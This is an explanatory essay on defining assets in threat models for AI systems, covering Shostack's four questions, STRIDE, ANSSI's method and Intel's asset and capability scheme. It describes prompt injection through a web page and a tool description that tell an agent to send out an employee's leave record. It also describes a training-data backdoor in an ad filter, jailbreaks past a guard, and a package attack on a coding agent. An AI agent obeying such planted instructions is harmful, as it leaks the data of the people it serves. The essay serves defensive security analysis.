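# How assets are defined in threat models of AI systems and agents

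## What an asset is in a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of what someone is protecting, from whom, how an attacker could get at it and what the defenders will do about it. Engineers write threat models while designing or changing software, hoping to find flaws while they are still easy to fix. The thing being protected is usually called an *asset*. A bank's obvious asset is money, and a hospital's might be patient records. What counts as an asset is less settled for an AI system. An analyst can build a list of assets from the parts of the system that someone could steal or corrupt, such as the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its instructions and its stored memory. The analyst can also build the list from the people the system's actions could hurt, including some who have never heard of it.

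Security specialists also use "threat model" in a looser sense, in which a few words can answer the question "what's your threat model?" *Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2014), a standard textbook, lists typical answers, such as someone with physical access to the machine, or the network of a coffee shop or hotel. These answers identify an attacker but not the asset.

### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, organises the longer kind of threat model around four questions. The team first asks "What are we working on?" and describes the system, often in a whiteboard sketch. It then asks "What can go wrong?" and, for each problem it finds, "What are we going to do about it?" Finally, it reviews the finished work by asking "Did we do a good job?"

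The questions have spread well beyond his clients. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* adapts them for people who write web standards, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* uses them with one change, which is that the job has to be "good enough".

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains the wording of the four questions. "What are we working on?" limits the scope. If one team builds a mobile app and another builds the servers behind it, each team looks at its own part. Asking "what are we building?" would bring in finished parts that nobody plans to change. Teams look for threats by asking "What can go wrong?", which Shostack prefers to "what are the threats?" because people then argue less about terminology. A team can answer the third question by reducing a risk, removing it, accepting it or transferring it to someone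 else. The fourth question covers both the result and whether it was worth the effort.

None of the four questions contains the word "asset". Assets usually come up with the second question, about what can go wrong, because things go wrong for someone or with something. The international standard on information security risk (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines a vulnerability as a "weakness of an asset or control" that someone can exploit to bad effect. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an older guide with the same title as Shostack's book, puts assets first in its six stages. Shostack thinks most software teams should not start with assets. He finds that assets come up later, when a team has found a flaw and wants to know how much it matters.

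### The other terms, on one example

*Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (Onofri, 2025) gives an everyday example from W3C, the web standards body where Simone Onofri leads security work. An employee wants to add Barcelona's public holidays to the HR system. Doing this by hand means copying the dates from the Catalan government's website, logging in to the HR system and typing them in. An *agent* is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending email, buying goods or running code. An agent with a browser can do the whole task from a one-sentence request. It opens a window, finds the list, extracts the dates, asks for the employee's login details and enters the holidays.

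Defenders want three properties from such a system. The definitions here follow *Basic Concepts and Terminology* (2025), a University of Wisconsin course text.

- *Confidentiality* means that nobody reads information without authorisation. It fails if a stranger sees the employee's leave record.
- *Integrity* means that nobody creates, changes or destroys information without authorisation. It fails if someone slips false dates into the calendar.
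- *Availability* means that authorised people can use the system when they need it. It fails if a flood of requests takes the HR system offline.

The same course text applies the three properties to a bank vault. An intruder could count the money, swap it for fake bills or hide it elsewhere in the building. The text then acknowledges that real robbers want the money itself. The three properties suit information, but they fit awkwardly with some other things people can lose, including cash.

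Analysts often look for threats by considering how each security property could be violated. STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of attack, takes this approach. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* describes tampering as a violation of integrity, information disclosure as a violation of confidentiality, and denial of service as a limit on availability.

A team usually draws and searches a *data-flow diagram*, which shows the processes, data stores and outside parties, with arrows for the data that moves between them. For the holiday errand, the agent is a process, the HR database is a store, and the employee and the government website are outside parties. Separate arrows show the employee's request and the web page going to the agent, and the dates going into the database.

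A *trust boundary* is a line on the diagram where data passes between parts that the defender trusts to different degrees. Tufts University notes that people often draw it in dashed red. In the example, one such line runs between the agent and the website it reads, which the employee does not control. Onofri asks analysts to pay particular attention to the points where outside material enters, which for a browser agent are the user's input, other agents or plugins, and the web.

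The web matters so much because of *prompt injection*, an attack that places instructions in text the model reads, so that it acts for the attacker. Onofri explains that language models cannot always distinguish legitimate from malicious input. Suppose someone adds an instruction to the holiday page for any AI reader to copy the employee's leave record into a web form. If the model follows it, it sends the record under the employee's own login, without the attacker having to guess a password.

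### Three meanings of "asset"

The asset in that story could be the leave record, the password, the model or the browser session, because people use the word in different ways. Shostack lists three meanings in *Assets, Again*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog: "things you want to protect, things attackers care about, and stepping stones."

Defenders often want to protect the same things attackers want to take. Shostack (2014), in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, uses a bank's money as the easy case, since the bank wants to keep it and thieves want to take it. But the two can differ. In the *Introduction* to his textbook, he imagines a householder listing precious things, including family photos and heirlooms. The photos may be irreplaceable to the family, but a burglar will probably leave them.

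Attackers may also want something that the defender never thought to value. *The Asset Trap*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, discusses the intrusion into US government networks through SolarWinds, which officials blamed on Russian hackers. A news report suggested nuclear secrets, vaccine data and weapons blueprints as possible targets. Shostack offered what he admitted was a guess, that the intruders wanted DKIM keys, which mail servers use to sign email. With those keys, an intruder could forge messages from officials that would pass any validity check, and he was fairly sure that nobody had listed them as assets. He allowed that the keys might be a means to another target rather than the goal itself, but thought the difference did not matter in this case.

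A *stepping stone* is something worth protecting only because an attacker could use it to reach something else of value. An appendix to Shostack's textbook lists sample assets under five headings (computers, people, processes, intangibles such as reputation, and stepping stones). It puts usernames and passwords under stepping stones, as assets "in the most limited sense". Six years earlier, in Microsoft's magazine column *Security Briefs*, Shostack had instead given a file of encrypted passwords as a plain example of an asset, beside a database of customers' credit cards. He defined digital assets there as things an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny you the use of, which divides the attacker's meaning of the word by confidentiality, integrity and availability.

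Both classifications are reasonable because a password fits all three meanings. For example, a thief might copy the password that the employee gives to the holiday agent.

- It is a thing to protect. The employee and the employer both want it to stay secret, and the employer spends money on keeping it so.
- It is a thing attackers want. Thieves collect passwords and sell them, sometimes without ever logging in.
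- It is a stepping stone. By itself it is a string of characters. The damage comes when the login opens the leave records, or some other account where the employee used the same password.

The meaning an analyst has in mind affects the defence. An analyst who thinks of the password as a secret will encrypt the file that holds it, while one who thinks of it as a stepping stone will ask what it opens, and may give the agent a separate account that can only enter holidays. If the entry in an asset list is just "password", the reader has to guess which meaning the writer intended.

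### Primary and supporting assets

Risk managers, who deal with whole organisations more than single pieces of software, divide assets differently. The standard ISO/IEC 27005 defines an asset as anything of value to the organisation (ISO/IEC, 2008). Primary assets are the organisation's information and business processes, and supporting assets are whatever these rely on, such as hardware, software, networks, staff and buildings.

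The French national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, makes the same division in its own risk method and calls the primary assets "business assets". A business asset, in ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019), is "an important component for the organisation accomplishing its mission". A supporting asset is a "component of the information system on which one or several business assets are based". The guide works through a fictional company that makes vaccines:

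| Business asset | Kind | Supporting assets |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Process | Internal servers with all the research data; external servers, run by laboratories, with part of it; antigen production systems |
| Manufacturing vaccines | Process | Large-scale production systems |
| Traceability and control | Information | Internal servers with the traceability and control data |

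In the table, research depends on three supporting assets, and internal servers support two business assets, so a single break-in to those servers could damage both.

In the first workshop of ANSSI's method, managers, business teams and IT staff pick the business assets, usually five to ten, and link one to three supporting assets to each. For every business asset, they ask what harm would follow if it became unavailable or if someone altered or disclosed it. ANSSI calls each such outcome a *feared event*, and the group grades its severity. A later workshop traces the technical steps of an attack through the supporting assets and estimates how likely the attack is to succeed. Severity and likelihood together determine the level of risk. A supporting asset such as a server is important only because business assets depend on it.

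ANSSI's two kinds of asset only partly match Shostack's three meanings. ANSSI describes business assets both as what matters to the organisation's mission and as what an attacker would want to attack, which Shostack treats as separate meanings. A supporting asset is also not always a stepping stone. A thief who reaches the research server has already reached the research data, while an administrator, whom ANSSI also counts as a supporting asset, is more likely to interest the thief as a way in.

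Both definitions refer to an asset's value to one organisation. ISO/IEC likewise describe information security risk in terms of harm to an organisation. With an agent, the harm may fall on someone other than the organisation.

### Two ways of making the list

Anyone who wants a list of assets for an AI system can start from the system or from the people around it.

A *component list* names the parts of the system. Onofri's diagram of a browser agent sorts them into four groups (application, model, infrastructure and data) and includes items as specific as training data and the storage that holds the model. A component list for the holiday agent would include the model's weights, its standing instructions, the browser, any memory of earlier tasks and the employee's login details. The analyst then asks how someone could steal, corrupt or disable each part.

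A *victim-and-value list* names the parties who could be harmed, called *victims*, and what each could lose. A victim need not use or own the system. The *owner* is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and gives it access to resources, and can also be a victim. For the holiday agent, the list might include the employee's privacy, the accuracy of the employer's records, the privacy of colleagues' leave if the login gives access to it, and the Catalan government's use of its website if the agent overloads it with requests. The analyst works backwards from each loss to the ways the agent could cause it.

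With enough care, either list can be derived from the other, by asking who suffers when a component fails or which components could cause a loss. In practice, people leave things out. *Threat modeling the Dread Pirate Roberts way* (2014), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, illustrates this with a scene from *The Princess Bride* in which three men plan to storm a castle. Their leader wishes for a wheelbarrow, then asks why nobody listed the one they have among their assets. His companions knew about it but hadn't thought it worth mentioning. Shostack considers such omissions predictable and even desirable, because a model that included everything would be useless. He adds that there is no rule for which assets to include.

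A threat to an asset nobody listed is easily missed, although ANSSI points out that unlisted business assets can still benefit from the measures that protect the others. The two methods tend to leave out different assets. An analyst who lists only the parts of the holiday agent may never think of the government's website, while one who lists only the people around the errand may forget the company that trained the model and so miss the theft of the weights.

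## Practitioners' arguments over starting from assets

For several years Microsoft asked its engineers to list assets, then dropped the step. Its staff explained why in blog posts, slides and articles. Gunnar Peterson, who reviewed Shostack's textbook, disagreed with part of their reasoning. They were all writing about ordinary software, and some of their arguments apply to AI systems better than others.

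### The asset step at Microsoft

Two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, wrote down the company's first threat-modelling method in 1999. Colleagues published several more over the next seven years, and some teams made their own. Microsoft's 2003 guide put assets first but had only two sentences on identifying them. Its examples were a customer database, web pages and a site's availability.

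Meier and Mackman, who had co-written the guide, soon changed its starting point. In *Create a Threat Model for a Web Application at Design Time* (2005), they and Wastell had teams start from security objectives and suggested asking, "What do you not want to happen?" One possible answer was an attacker stealing users' credentials. They still asked about customer data and about intangible assets such as the company's reputation. They also told teams that got stuck on a step to skip ahead to the threats.

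In *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2026), Shostack recalls that on his first day at Microsoft, in June 2006, a manager told him something like "This threat modeling thing isn't working. Fix it." Sessions went well when one of a few experts was in the room, but otherwise the work "sometimes went sideways". The Windows division alone had 6,000 engineers, far too many for those experts to work with in person.

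In a 2007 post, Shostack blamed much of the trouble with threat modelling at Microsoft on complexity. The company had taught several processes, some with as many as eleven steps, and he believed their designers had given novices techniques that worked for experts. One of his examples was "asset enumeration" for GDI, the library that Windows programs use to draw text and graphics. A security expert might be able to say what assets GDI owns, he wrote, but anyone else would "come to a screeching halt" and have no way to judge whether they could skip the step and return to it. Shostack's 2008 slides list the same difficulty among the old process's "pain points": "We're a component, we don't have assets."

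It's easy to see why a team would say that, since a drawing library has no customer accounts or passwords of its own. But a flaw in it could still hurt someone, for example by letting a malicious picture take over the computer of whoever opens it. What that person stands to lose is outside the library, so a team looking for assets inside its own component won't find it. Asking who could be hurt would have led the GDI team to "everything on the user's computer", but that answer applies to a great many Windows components and doesn't help any team find the weaknesses in its own code.

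### Drawing the system instead

The replacement had four steps: draw the system, list the threats, deal with them and check the result. To list the threats, engineers took each element of the data-flow diagram and asked which of the six STRIDE categories applied to it. The examples below come from Shostack's slides, and the last column follows a 2006 article he wrote with three colleagues at Microsoft.

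| Threat | Property it violates | Example | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication (people and systems are who they claim to be) | Pretending to be microsoft.com | Processes, outside parties |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data as it crosses a network | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (nobody can deny what they did) | Denying having sent an email | Processes, outside parties |
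| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Publishing a list of customers on a website | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Availability | Crashing a website | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation (people can do only what their permissions allow) | A limited user becoming an administrator | Processes |

The 2006 article applies this to a fictional company, Fabrikam, whose system collects accounting files from its sales staff and produces weekly reports. One arrow on the diagram represents sales data sent to the server. Someone could alter the data on the way, read it, or block the server on the last day of a quarter, when that would do the most harm. Another arrow represents the list of sales staff's computers. A competitor might want to know who the salespeople are, and so might an insider if layoffs are coming. The article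 advises engineers to assume that somebody will want the data, even if they can't imagine why, so a team can find a threat without first deciding what is valuable.

The method also relies on what developers already know. Shostack (2009), in *Getting Started With The SDL Threat Modeling Tool*, follows a fictional program manager called Paul, who selects a database in Microsoft's tool, gets a set of questions about tampering, and realises that nobody has specified who can connect to the database. Shostack explains that assets haven't come up because many engineers "understand their software better than they understand the concept of assets". Teams could file each threat as a bug and each defence as a feature, which fitted the way they already worked.

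Christl and Tarrach (2021), in *The analysis approach of ThreatGet*, add that a team can use the approach while a system is still being planned, and that it is well suited to automation. They agree that developers don't usually think in terms of assets or business goals, but they cite Shostack's textbook and *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* (Gumbley, 2020) for this. Shostack gave Gumbley feedback, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

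The most familiar of STRIDE's faults is the length of its output. Each element in the table is subject to between two and six kinds of threat. Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), puts a typical diagram at 10 to 150 elements, so a team might have to consider 20 to 900 combinations. To shorten the work, the 2006 article suggests merging similar elements inside the same trust boundary, and the 2008 slides set a minimum of checking only the elements that touch a boundary.

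In *TRACE*, Beyer (2026) calls this growth "threat explosion" and adds that the results depend on the quality of the diagram and that STRIDE has no built-in way to rank threats. To decide which of hundreds of threats to fix first, a team needs to know what each part of the system holds. The Fabrikam article also raises this issue, with the question of whether the database contains Social Security numbers or medical information. Tuma and colleagues study a variant called eSTRIDE, in which analysts examine the assets before they look for threats and work from a shortened table.

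The 2006 paper also acknowledges that checking parts one at a time can't prove a whole system secure. Two components that each resist spoofing may become vulnerable when connected, often because the larger system breaks an assumption one of them relied on.

Another gap in the table matters more for agents: it lists only two threats for outside parties, spoofing and repudiation. For the government's website in the holiday errand, an analyst following the table would ask whether someone could impersonate the site, or whether its operator could deny having published something. The table wouldn't prompt the analyst to ask whether the agent could overload the site.

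Shostack expected other organisations to extend or replace the table. Two colleagues, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, had analysed vulnerabilities from a public catalogue and Microsoft's security response centre, and the table focuses on problems that Microsoft would issue an update to fix.

Beyer makes the related complaint that STRIDE's categories leave out who the actor is and whether the action was authorised. An administrator can do great damage without exceeding any permission. An agent that follows a planted instruction under an employee's own login can likewise do damage within its permissions, although an analyst might still catch that case under information disclosure. Beyer proposes a rival method that makes assets one of five things to model, and he leaves its empirical validation as an open question.

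### Peterson's objection

Peterson did not object to starting from software at a software company. At a bank, a supply chain or a healthcare company, he thought it was easier to make progress by starting from "accounts, confidential data, supplier access, and so on". More of the organisation could take part, and the resulting threats were easier to link to an effect on the business.

Shostack replied in 2014 with the example of a retail bank, a kind of system he knew from his own work, treating money as its only asset for simplicity. Almost everything the bank runs has some access to the general ledger, which looks like the obvious starting point because it is the one place money really moves. The systems with access include the website that shows customers their balances, the card systems and the links to other banks. Even tax software can often move money, to meet withholding rules. A team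 that traces every route to the money ends up drawing the software anyway, and this takes more work because the team also needs people who can explain the business processes.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects starting from assets to narrow the search. It does less to answer Peterson's point about participation, since Shostack sees involving extra people as a drawback and Peterson wants those people to take part. The tax software is also an awkward example for Shostack's side. A diagram would show an arrow from the software to the ledger, but only someone who asks what the software could do to a customer's money would find the arrow alarming.

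By the end, the two held similar views. Shostack agreed that assets are a great way to connect threats to business impact. He also accepted that a consultant working for senior managers might start from the money, because the managers often don't know how their systems fit together. He concluded that "it depends who you are", and that people who know the software would start from the software.

Gumbley's guide combines the two approaches. A team first draws its system, then marks the data and services with business value, then considers the threats. If the marking takes more than five minutes, it has probably taken too long. In his example, an online grocer adds a page where customers can check their details, and the team marks the stored personal information and the login credentials.

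### Which lists the arguments count against

In his textbook, Shostack argues that there is "no direct line from assets to threats", so a team with any asset list still needs a method for finding what could go wrong. Listing "the privacy of colleagues' leave" doesn't show how a holiday agent could expose it, and listing "the agent's memory" doesn't show how someone could corrupt it. But a diagram isn't enough to find threats either. Microsoft's engineers had to apply STRIDE to their diagrams, much as participants in ANSSI's workshops work through a set of questions about each business asset. Shostack's argument shows that an asset list is not enough, but it doesn't settle whether a team should start with one.

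Christl and Tarrach object that asset lists grow with the number of stakeholders and the size of the system, and that the entries depend heavily on whom the analyst asks. A victim-and-value list grows more with the number of stakeholders, and a component list with the number of parts. Methods that don't start from assets can have both problems too. STRIDE also produces long lists, and when Christl and Tarrach tried Microsoft's modelling tool, they found that nearly identical diagrams of the same system, drawn by different people, could give different results.

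Other objections apply only to asset lists made up of system components. In "Assets, Again", the undated Shostack + Friends Blog post that gives his three meanings of the word, Shostack criticises a process someone had sent him for comment. It listed infrastructure, software, protocols and data storage as assets. He asks why a protocol is an asset, and what the word adds to simply saying "computers and applications". In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* (2008), he wrote more bluntly that "that way lies madness" when people treat an element of the diagram, such as a web server, as an asset.

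In both cases the list repeats what is already on the diagram. A list of victims and things of value doesn't have this problem, because a diagram seldom shows what anyone could lose. The objection also doesn't apply to some entries on a component list. A model's weights are part of an AI system, but a thief might also want them for their own sake. It is much harder to justify listing the protocol that connects the model to its tools as an asset.

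"Assets, Again" also argues that a team that isn't working on the infrastructure can leave it to the operations staff, who have their own threat model. This is sensible when somebody does have that job. In the holiday errand, the operator of the government's website presumably models attacks on it, but may know nothing about the employer's agent. If the employer also leaves out how its agent could affect the website, probably nobody will consider it.

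The GDI complaint depends on who is doing the analysis and how much of the system it covers. The library's engineers could easily have listed its parts but had trouble saying which were valuable. A team responsible for a whole payroll product would have had much less trouble. Shostack's preference for starting from software also depends on the analyst. It suits a company that builds an agent, but an employer who buys one may know much more about its own leave records than about the agent's internals. By Shostack's own rule, that employer has less reason to start with the software.

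### What experience reports can show

Experience reports are good evidence that a step confused people. Shostack's job was to help product teams with threat modelling, and if engineers stopped at asset enumeration, the instructions weren't working for them. The reports also suggest what helped. According to a post accompanying Microsoft's *stride chart* (2007), staff used to ask engineers to brainstorm threats and found that this "works a lot better with some structure".

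Shostack's accounts are much weaker evidence that the new method found more flaws. When Microsoft dropped assets, it also cut the number of steps, removed jargon, improved the training and began treating threats as bugs, so any improvement could have come from those changes instead. Shostack gives no count of flaws found before and after, and he was judging a process that he ran. When an anonymous reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, he replied in the 2008 paper, "I make no such claim." He claimed only that they were useful, and he listed how to measure threat models as an open research problem. His accounts also differ on the number of steps. Those from 2007 and 2008 mention up to eleven, while in 2026 he remembered roughly seventeen, depending on the version.

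Microsoft has since gone back to listing assets. Its general guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, puts them in the first step, alongside the system's uses, with examples that range from machine learning models to customer trust. Its 2026 advice on AI systems also starts with assets. The general guidance still recommends STRIDE to novices, but warns that it may miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. In 2008 Shostack reported that advice to think like an attacker was meaningless to many engineers, and compared it to asking security experts to think like a professional chef. Microsoft now holds that threats are easier to identify once a team has identified its assets, which is close to the opposite of Shostack's 2008 conclusion. Neither Microsoft nor Shostack gives figures to support their view.

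## Listing the components of an AI system as its assets

An AI system has more obvious candidates for assets, such as its weights and training data, than the drawing library whose assets Microsoft's engineers struggled to identify. Since 2022, several groups have published lists of these candidates for analysts to use. Most of the lists come with a method for finding threats, which the groups then try on one or two systems they chose.

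### A list by level

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, define an asset as any valuable object "owned by the organization". They sort the assets of machine-learning systems into five levels:

- *Data*: access keys, datasets, models and their parameters, source code and libraries.
- *Software*: models offered as an online service, applications in use, and the containers and virtual machines that run them.
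- *Storage*: databases, files and storage buckets.
- *System*: servers, racks, clusters and data centres.
- *Network*: firewalls, routers, gateways, switches and load balancers.

Much of this would appear on an asset list for any company with a website. Tidjon and Khomh list typical weaknesses for each level, such as model theft or weak database authentication. They also record who can do what to each asset, on a scale as simple as none, read or write. In their example, a user called John has write access to a training data file. The scale doesn't capture how John's changes would affect a model later trained on the file.

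*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) kept both the five levels and the rule that an organisation owns its assets. Under that rule, the Catalan government's website can't be an asset in the employer's threat model of the holiday agent.

### Intel's eight asset types

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) try to work out how damage spreads from one part of an AI system to another. They start from the fact that training produces a model's rules from the data and settings that developers choose. An attacker who can't access the model directly may still be able to change it through the data, the training process or the tests that developers rely on.

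The researchers sort what an attacker might target into eight types of asset. The last column below applies them to the holiday agent.

| Asset type | What it covers | In the holiday errand |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Everything the model processes, including the user's request, earlier conversation, standing instructions, and the descriptions and results of tools | The employee's request and the text of the government's web page |
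| Outputs | Generated text, error messages and requests to use a tool | The command that enters a date in the HR system |
| Output details or explanations | Confidence scores, reasoning steps, and which inputs affected the answer | The agent's notes on why it chose a date |
| Dataset | Data for training, validation or retrieval, with its labels and records of origin | The text that the developer used to train the model |
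| Model parameters | The weights, the values the model computes as it runs, and updates during training | The model's weights |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Rules and thresholds for judging the data or the model | The error rate at which the employer would stop using the agent |
| Validation or monitoring results | Performance reports and patterns of error | A record of the dates that the agent got wrong |
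| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model's structure, data processing and training | The number of layers in the model |

Some assets are listed separately because of particular attacks. Output details are separate from outputs because certain attacks need the confidence scores as well as the answer. Validation results are on the list because an attacker can use a report of a model's weak spots to decide what to target.

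The criteria are the least clear of the eight. The main text gives the same five examples for them as for inputs, apparently by mistake in copying, while an appendix gives corporate or regulatory governance.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count stepping stones as assets, so the key that encrypts personal data goes on the list beside the data itself.

### Nine things an attacker might be able to do

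The Intel method divides confidentiality into four degrees of reading and integrity into four degrees of writing, and leaves availability undivided. That gives nine *capabilities* an attacker could have over an asset.

| Property | Capability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Inspect | Read the whole asset |
| Confidentiality | Partially inspect | Read some of it |
| Confidentiality | Indirectly inspect | Infer something about it from how the system uses it |
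| Confidentiality | Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it |
| Integrity | Make arbitrary changes | Change any part, without constraint |
| Integrity | Make limited changes | Change only some of it, or only in ways that escape notice |
| Integrity | Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset |
| Integrity | Contribute | Add data to it without being able to read the rest |
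| Availability | Withhold | Prevent access to it |

An attacker can sometimes turn a weak capability into a strong one. For example, an attacker who can time a model's responses can work out the model's structure if the timings depend on it closely enough. Programmers can prevent this by making the code take the same time whatever the structure.

In the Intel scheme, stronger capabilities imply weaker ones. An attacker who can make limited changes to an asset can also influence it, contribute to it and read part of it. Some of these implications are debatable. For example, the scheme treats anyone who can make arbitrary changes to an asset as able to read all of it, although some systems let people overwrite a file without seeing it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues deliberately made the implications conservative, so that analysts would start with too many possibilities and rule some out.

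### From a part to the whole

The capabilities are useful mainly because rules define how they pass from one asset to another. A capability over part of an asset gives a usually weaker capability over the whole. A capability over one asset also gives an indirect and usually weaker capability over any asset that depends on it. For example, an attacker who can make arbitrary changes to a training dataset can influence the model trained on it. When one model's output becomes another's input, as when agents pass work to each other, the attacker's capabilities over the first model carry over to the second.

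Tool descriptions provide the clearest example. An agent that can use outside tools needs to know what each one does, so its software adds a short description of every tool to the prompt, alongside the user's request. The description often comes from whoever made the tool. If an attacker controls one of these descriptions, the analysis has three parts:

- Over the description, the attacker can make arbitrary changes.
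- Over the user's original request, the attacker has no capability, and can't even read it.
- Over the complete prompt, the attacker can contribute.

An attacker can carry out prompt injection just by contributing to an agent's input. Suppose the holiday agent uses a calendar tool made by an attacker, who has added an instruction to the tool's description for any agent to send the employee's leave record to an outside address. The attacker never sees the employee's request, but the planted instruction still gives them some influence over what the agent does, because the agent's outputs depend on its inputs.

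Intel ranks capabilities by how much control an attacker has over an asset, which puts contributing near the bottom. But an attacker with little control can still do a lot of harm, and contributing makes possible one of the most serious attacks on agents. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recognise this, and describe the capability as "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI".

The same reasoning applies to training data. Suppose a dataset combines data from a source the attacker controls with data from a trusted source. The attacker can make only limited changes to the data they control, because people will look it over while labelling it. They can't read the trusted data at all. But they can still contribute to the combined dataset, which may be enough to corrupt the model.

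An attacker's options also change over a system's life. Training normally only needs to read the dataset, so developers can block changes to it at that stage. The finished product usually doesn't include the dataset, so nobody can steal it directly from there. But models memorise some of their training data, so an attacker can still inspect it indirectly through clever queries.

### Matching attacks to a system

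Analysts use the assets and capabilities to build two lists. For the first, they go through each stage of the system's development and use, noting which asset types are present, where the weaknesses are and what capability each weakness would give an attacker. Intel calls this list the *adversary footprint*. The second list is a library of attacks, each described by the minimum capabilities an attacker needs to carry it out.

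An attack is possible if the footprint covers all of its requirements. For each capability *c* that the attack requires over an asset *a*, the footprint must include *a* with *c* or a capability that implies *c*.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give an example of a *backdoor attack*, in which someone teaches a model to misbehave whenever it sees a secret signal. An advertiser wants to get ads with racist or extremist images past an automatic filter. The advertiser arranges for some harmless images in the filter's training data to carry a faint pattern, so the filter learns to treat the pattern as a sign that an image is harmless. The advertiser then adds the same pattern to the racist or extremist ads.

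The advertiser could reach the training data in several ways. They could publish a doctored dataset and hope that the filter's developers use it, break into the developers' storage, or compromise a software library that alters images just before training. The easiest way is to submit harmless-looking images to a system that collects new training data, which requires only the ability to contribute. The advertiser must also be able to make limited changes to the images that the finished filter checks. An advertiser who can't afford the advertising space can't do this, so the attack fails.

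A weakness of the matching procedure is that it checks each requirement separately. If one person could contribute to the training data and another could buy ads, the procedure would report a possible backdoor attack even if the two weren't working together. The text tells analysts to treat different attackers separately, but the printed procedure has no step for this.

### The case for working from the bottom up

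Intel calls this approach "bottom-up" and contrasts it with methods that begin from a known attack. One such method uses ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE. A team picks an attack, follows its steps and checks whether each one could succeed against the product. When somebody discovers a new attack, the team has to check the product again.

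With a footprint, the team analyses its product once and compares the result with any number of attacks. If a company has ten products and fifty attacks to consider, checking every attack against every product by hand takes 500 analyses. Intel's method takes 60, one for each product and one for each attack, and a program can make the comparisons. Intel has built such a program, but the paper gives no results on how well it works. The saving also depends on the asset types staying much the same across products.

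The method also makes it easier for specialists to work together. A hardware engineer may know that an electrical fault would let someone briefly alter a model's weights, but not know what an attacker could do with that ability. The engineer records the capability, and the library lists the attacks that require it.

The library also partly answers Shostack's objection that there is no direct line from assets to threats. It links the two, but only for attacks that someone has already described and added.

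Many companies buy a trained model and can't inspect how the supplier made it. They can't trace an attack through every step, because some of the steps take place inside the supplier's systems. In the Intel method, the buyer instead writes down its assumptions about what an attacker might have been able to do to the model before delivery, and the reasons for those assumptions. The reasons could include records of where the training data came from, the supplier's reputation, or the fact that many researchers have studied the model. The assumptions go into the footprint in the same terms as the weaknesses the buyer found in its own system. Another team that uses the same model can reuse them as long as the reasons still hold.

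This is a sensible way to proceed when information is missing, but reputation and popularity are fairly weak evidence that nobody tampered with a model. If the buyer trusts the wrong supplier, the footprint will omit a capability that an attacker has, and the method will wrongly rule out the attacks that depend on it. A later reviewer can at least check the written reasons.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues don't want teams to give up starting from attacks. They recommend combining the two approaches where possible.

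### Intel's two worked cases

The main case is Enterprise RAG, a system that answers employees' questions from company documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The system converts documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and stores these lists in a *vector database*. Filters called LLM Guards check the prompt and the model's answer.

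The analysts listed seven critical assets: the source documents, the model that converts text into numbers, the vector database, the language model, the data for fine-tuning it, users' queries and the responses. They then identified three possible weaknesses. An attacker might get past the login and tamper with requests, bypass a guardrail with a prompt, or extract data from the vector database if its access controls failed.

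To *jailbreak* the system, or make it produce answers its makers wanted to block, an attacker would need to write a suitable query, get it past the guard and receive the unfiltered answer. The analysts concluded that the documents and the database were strongly protected, but that sophisticated prompts could bypass the guard. They recommended concentrating on the guard instead of adding defences everywhere.

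That advice is reasonable, but the case study is weak evidence for the method. The analysts don't report trying to bypass the guard or comparing their method with another way of analysing the system. Anyone who knew that people trick language models with prompts would have suspected the guard anyway. The analysis also makes little use of the nine capabilities. It mostly records whether an attacker could read, write or contribute, and for jailbreaking it uses "execute", which isn't one of the nine. The guard itself is missing from the seven critical assets, although a later table lists it as one.

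The other case is a coding agent that writes Rust programs and has access to the user's files and some system commands. An attacker publishes a malicious package with the same name as one of a company's private packages. The agent adds the package to a project by name without specifying the private version. The build tool then fetches the public one, and the attacker's code runs inside the project.

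According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, traditional analysis might focus on the environment where the code runs and miss this sequence, but they don't test this by carrying out a traditional analysis of the agent. Three of the agent's six assets (the place where it runs code, the user's project and the login for the package registry) don't fit comfortably into any of the eight types on their own list, so they had to go beyond it as soon as the system could act.

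Authors who apply their own method to a system they chose can show that the method can be completed and, sometimes without meaning to, where its categories don't fit. Their results can't establish that another team would reach the same conclusions, because the authors know the method far better than another team would. Nobody can tell what they missed unless someone else examines the same system.

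### ThreatFinderAI and its seven users

Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, a group based at the University of Zurich, had already raised part of this problem in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024). They criticised an earlier method, STRIDE-AI, because its developers had tested it on a single case without any users. They gave their own tool, ThreatFinderAI, to seven people.

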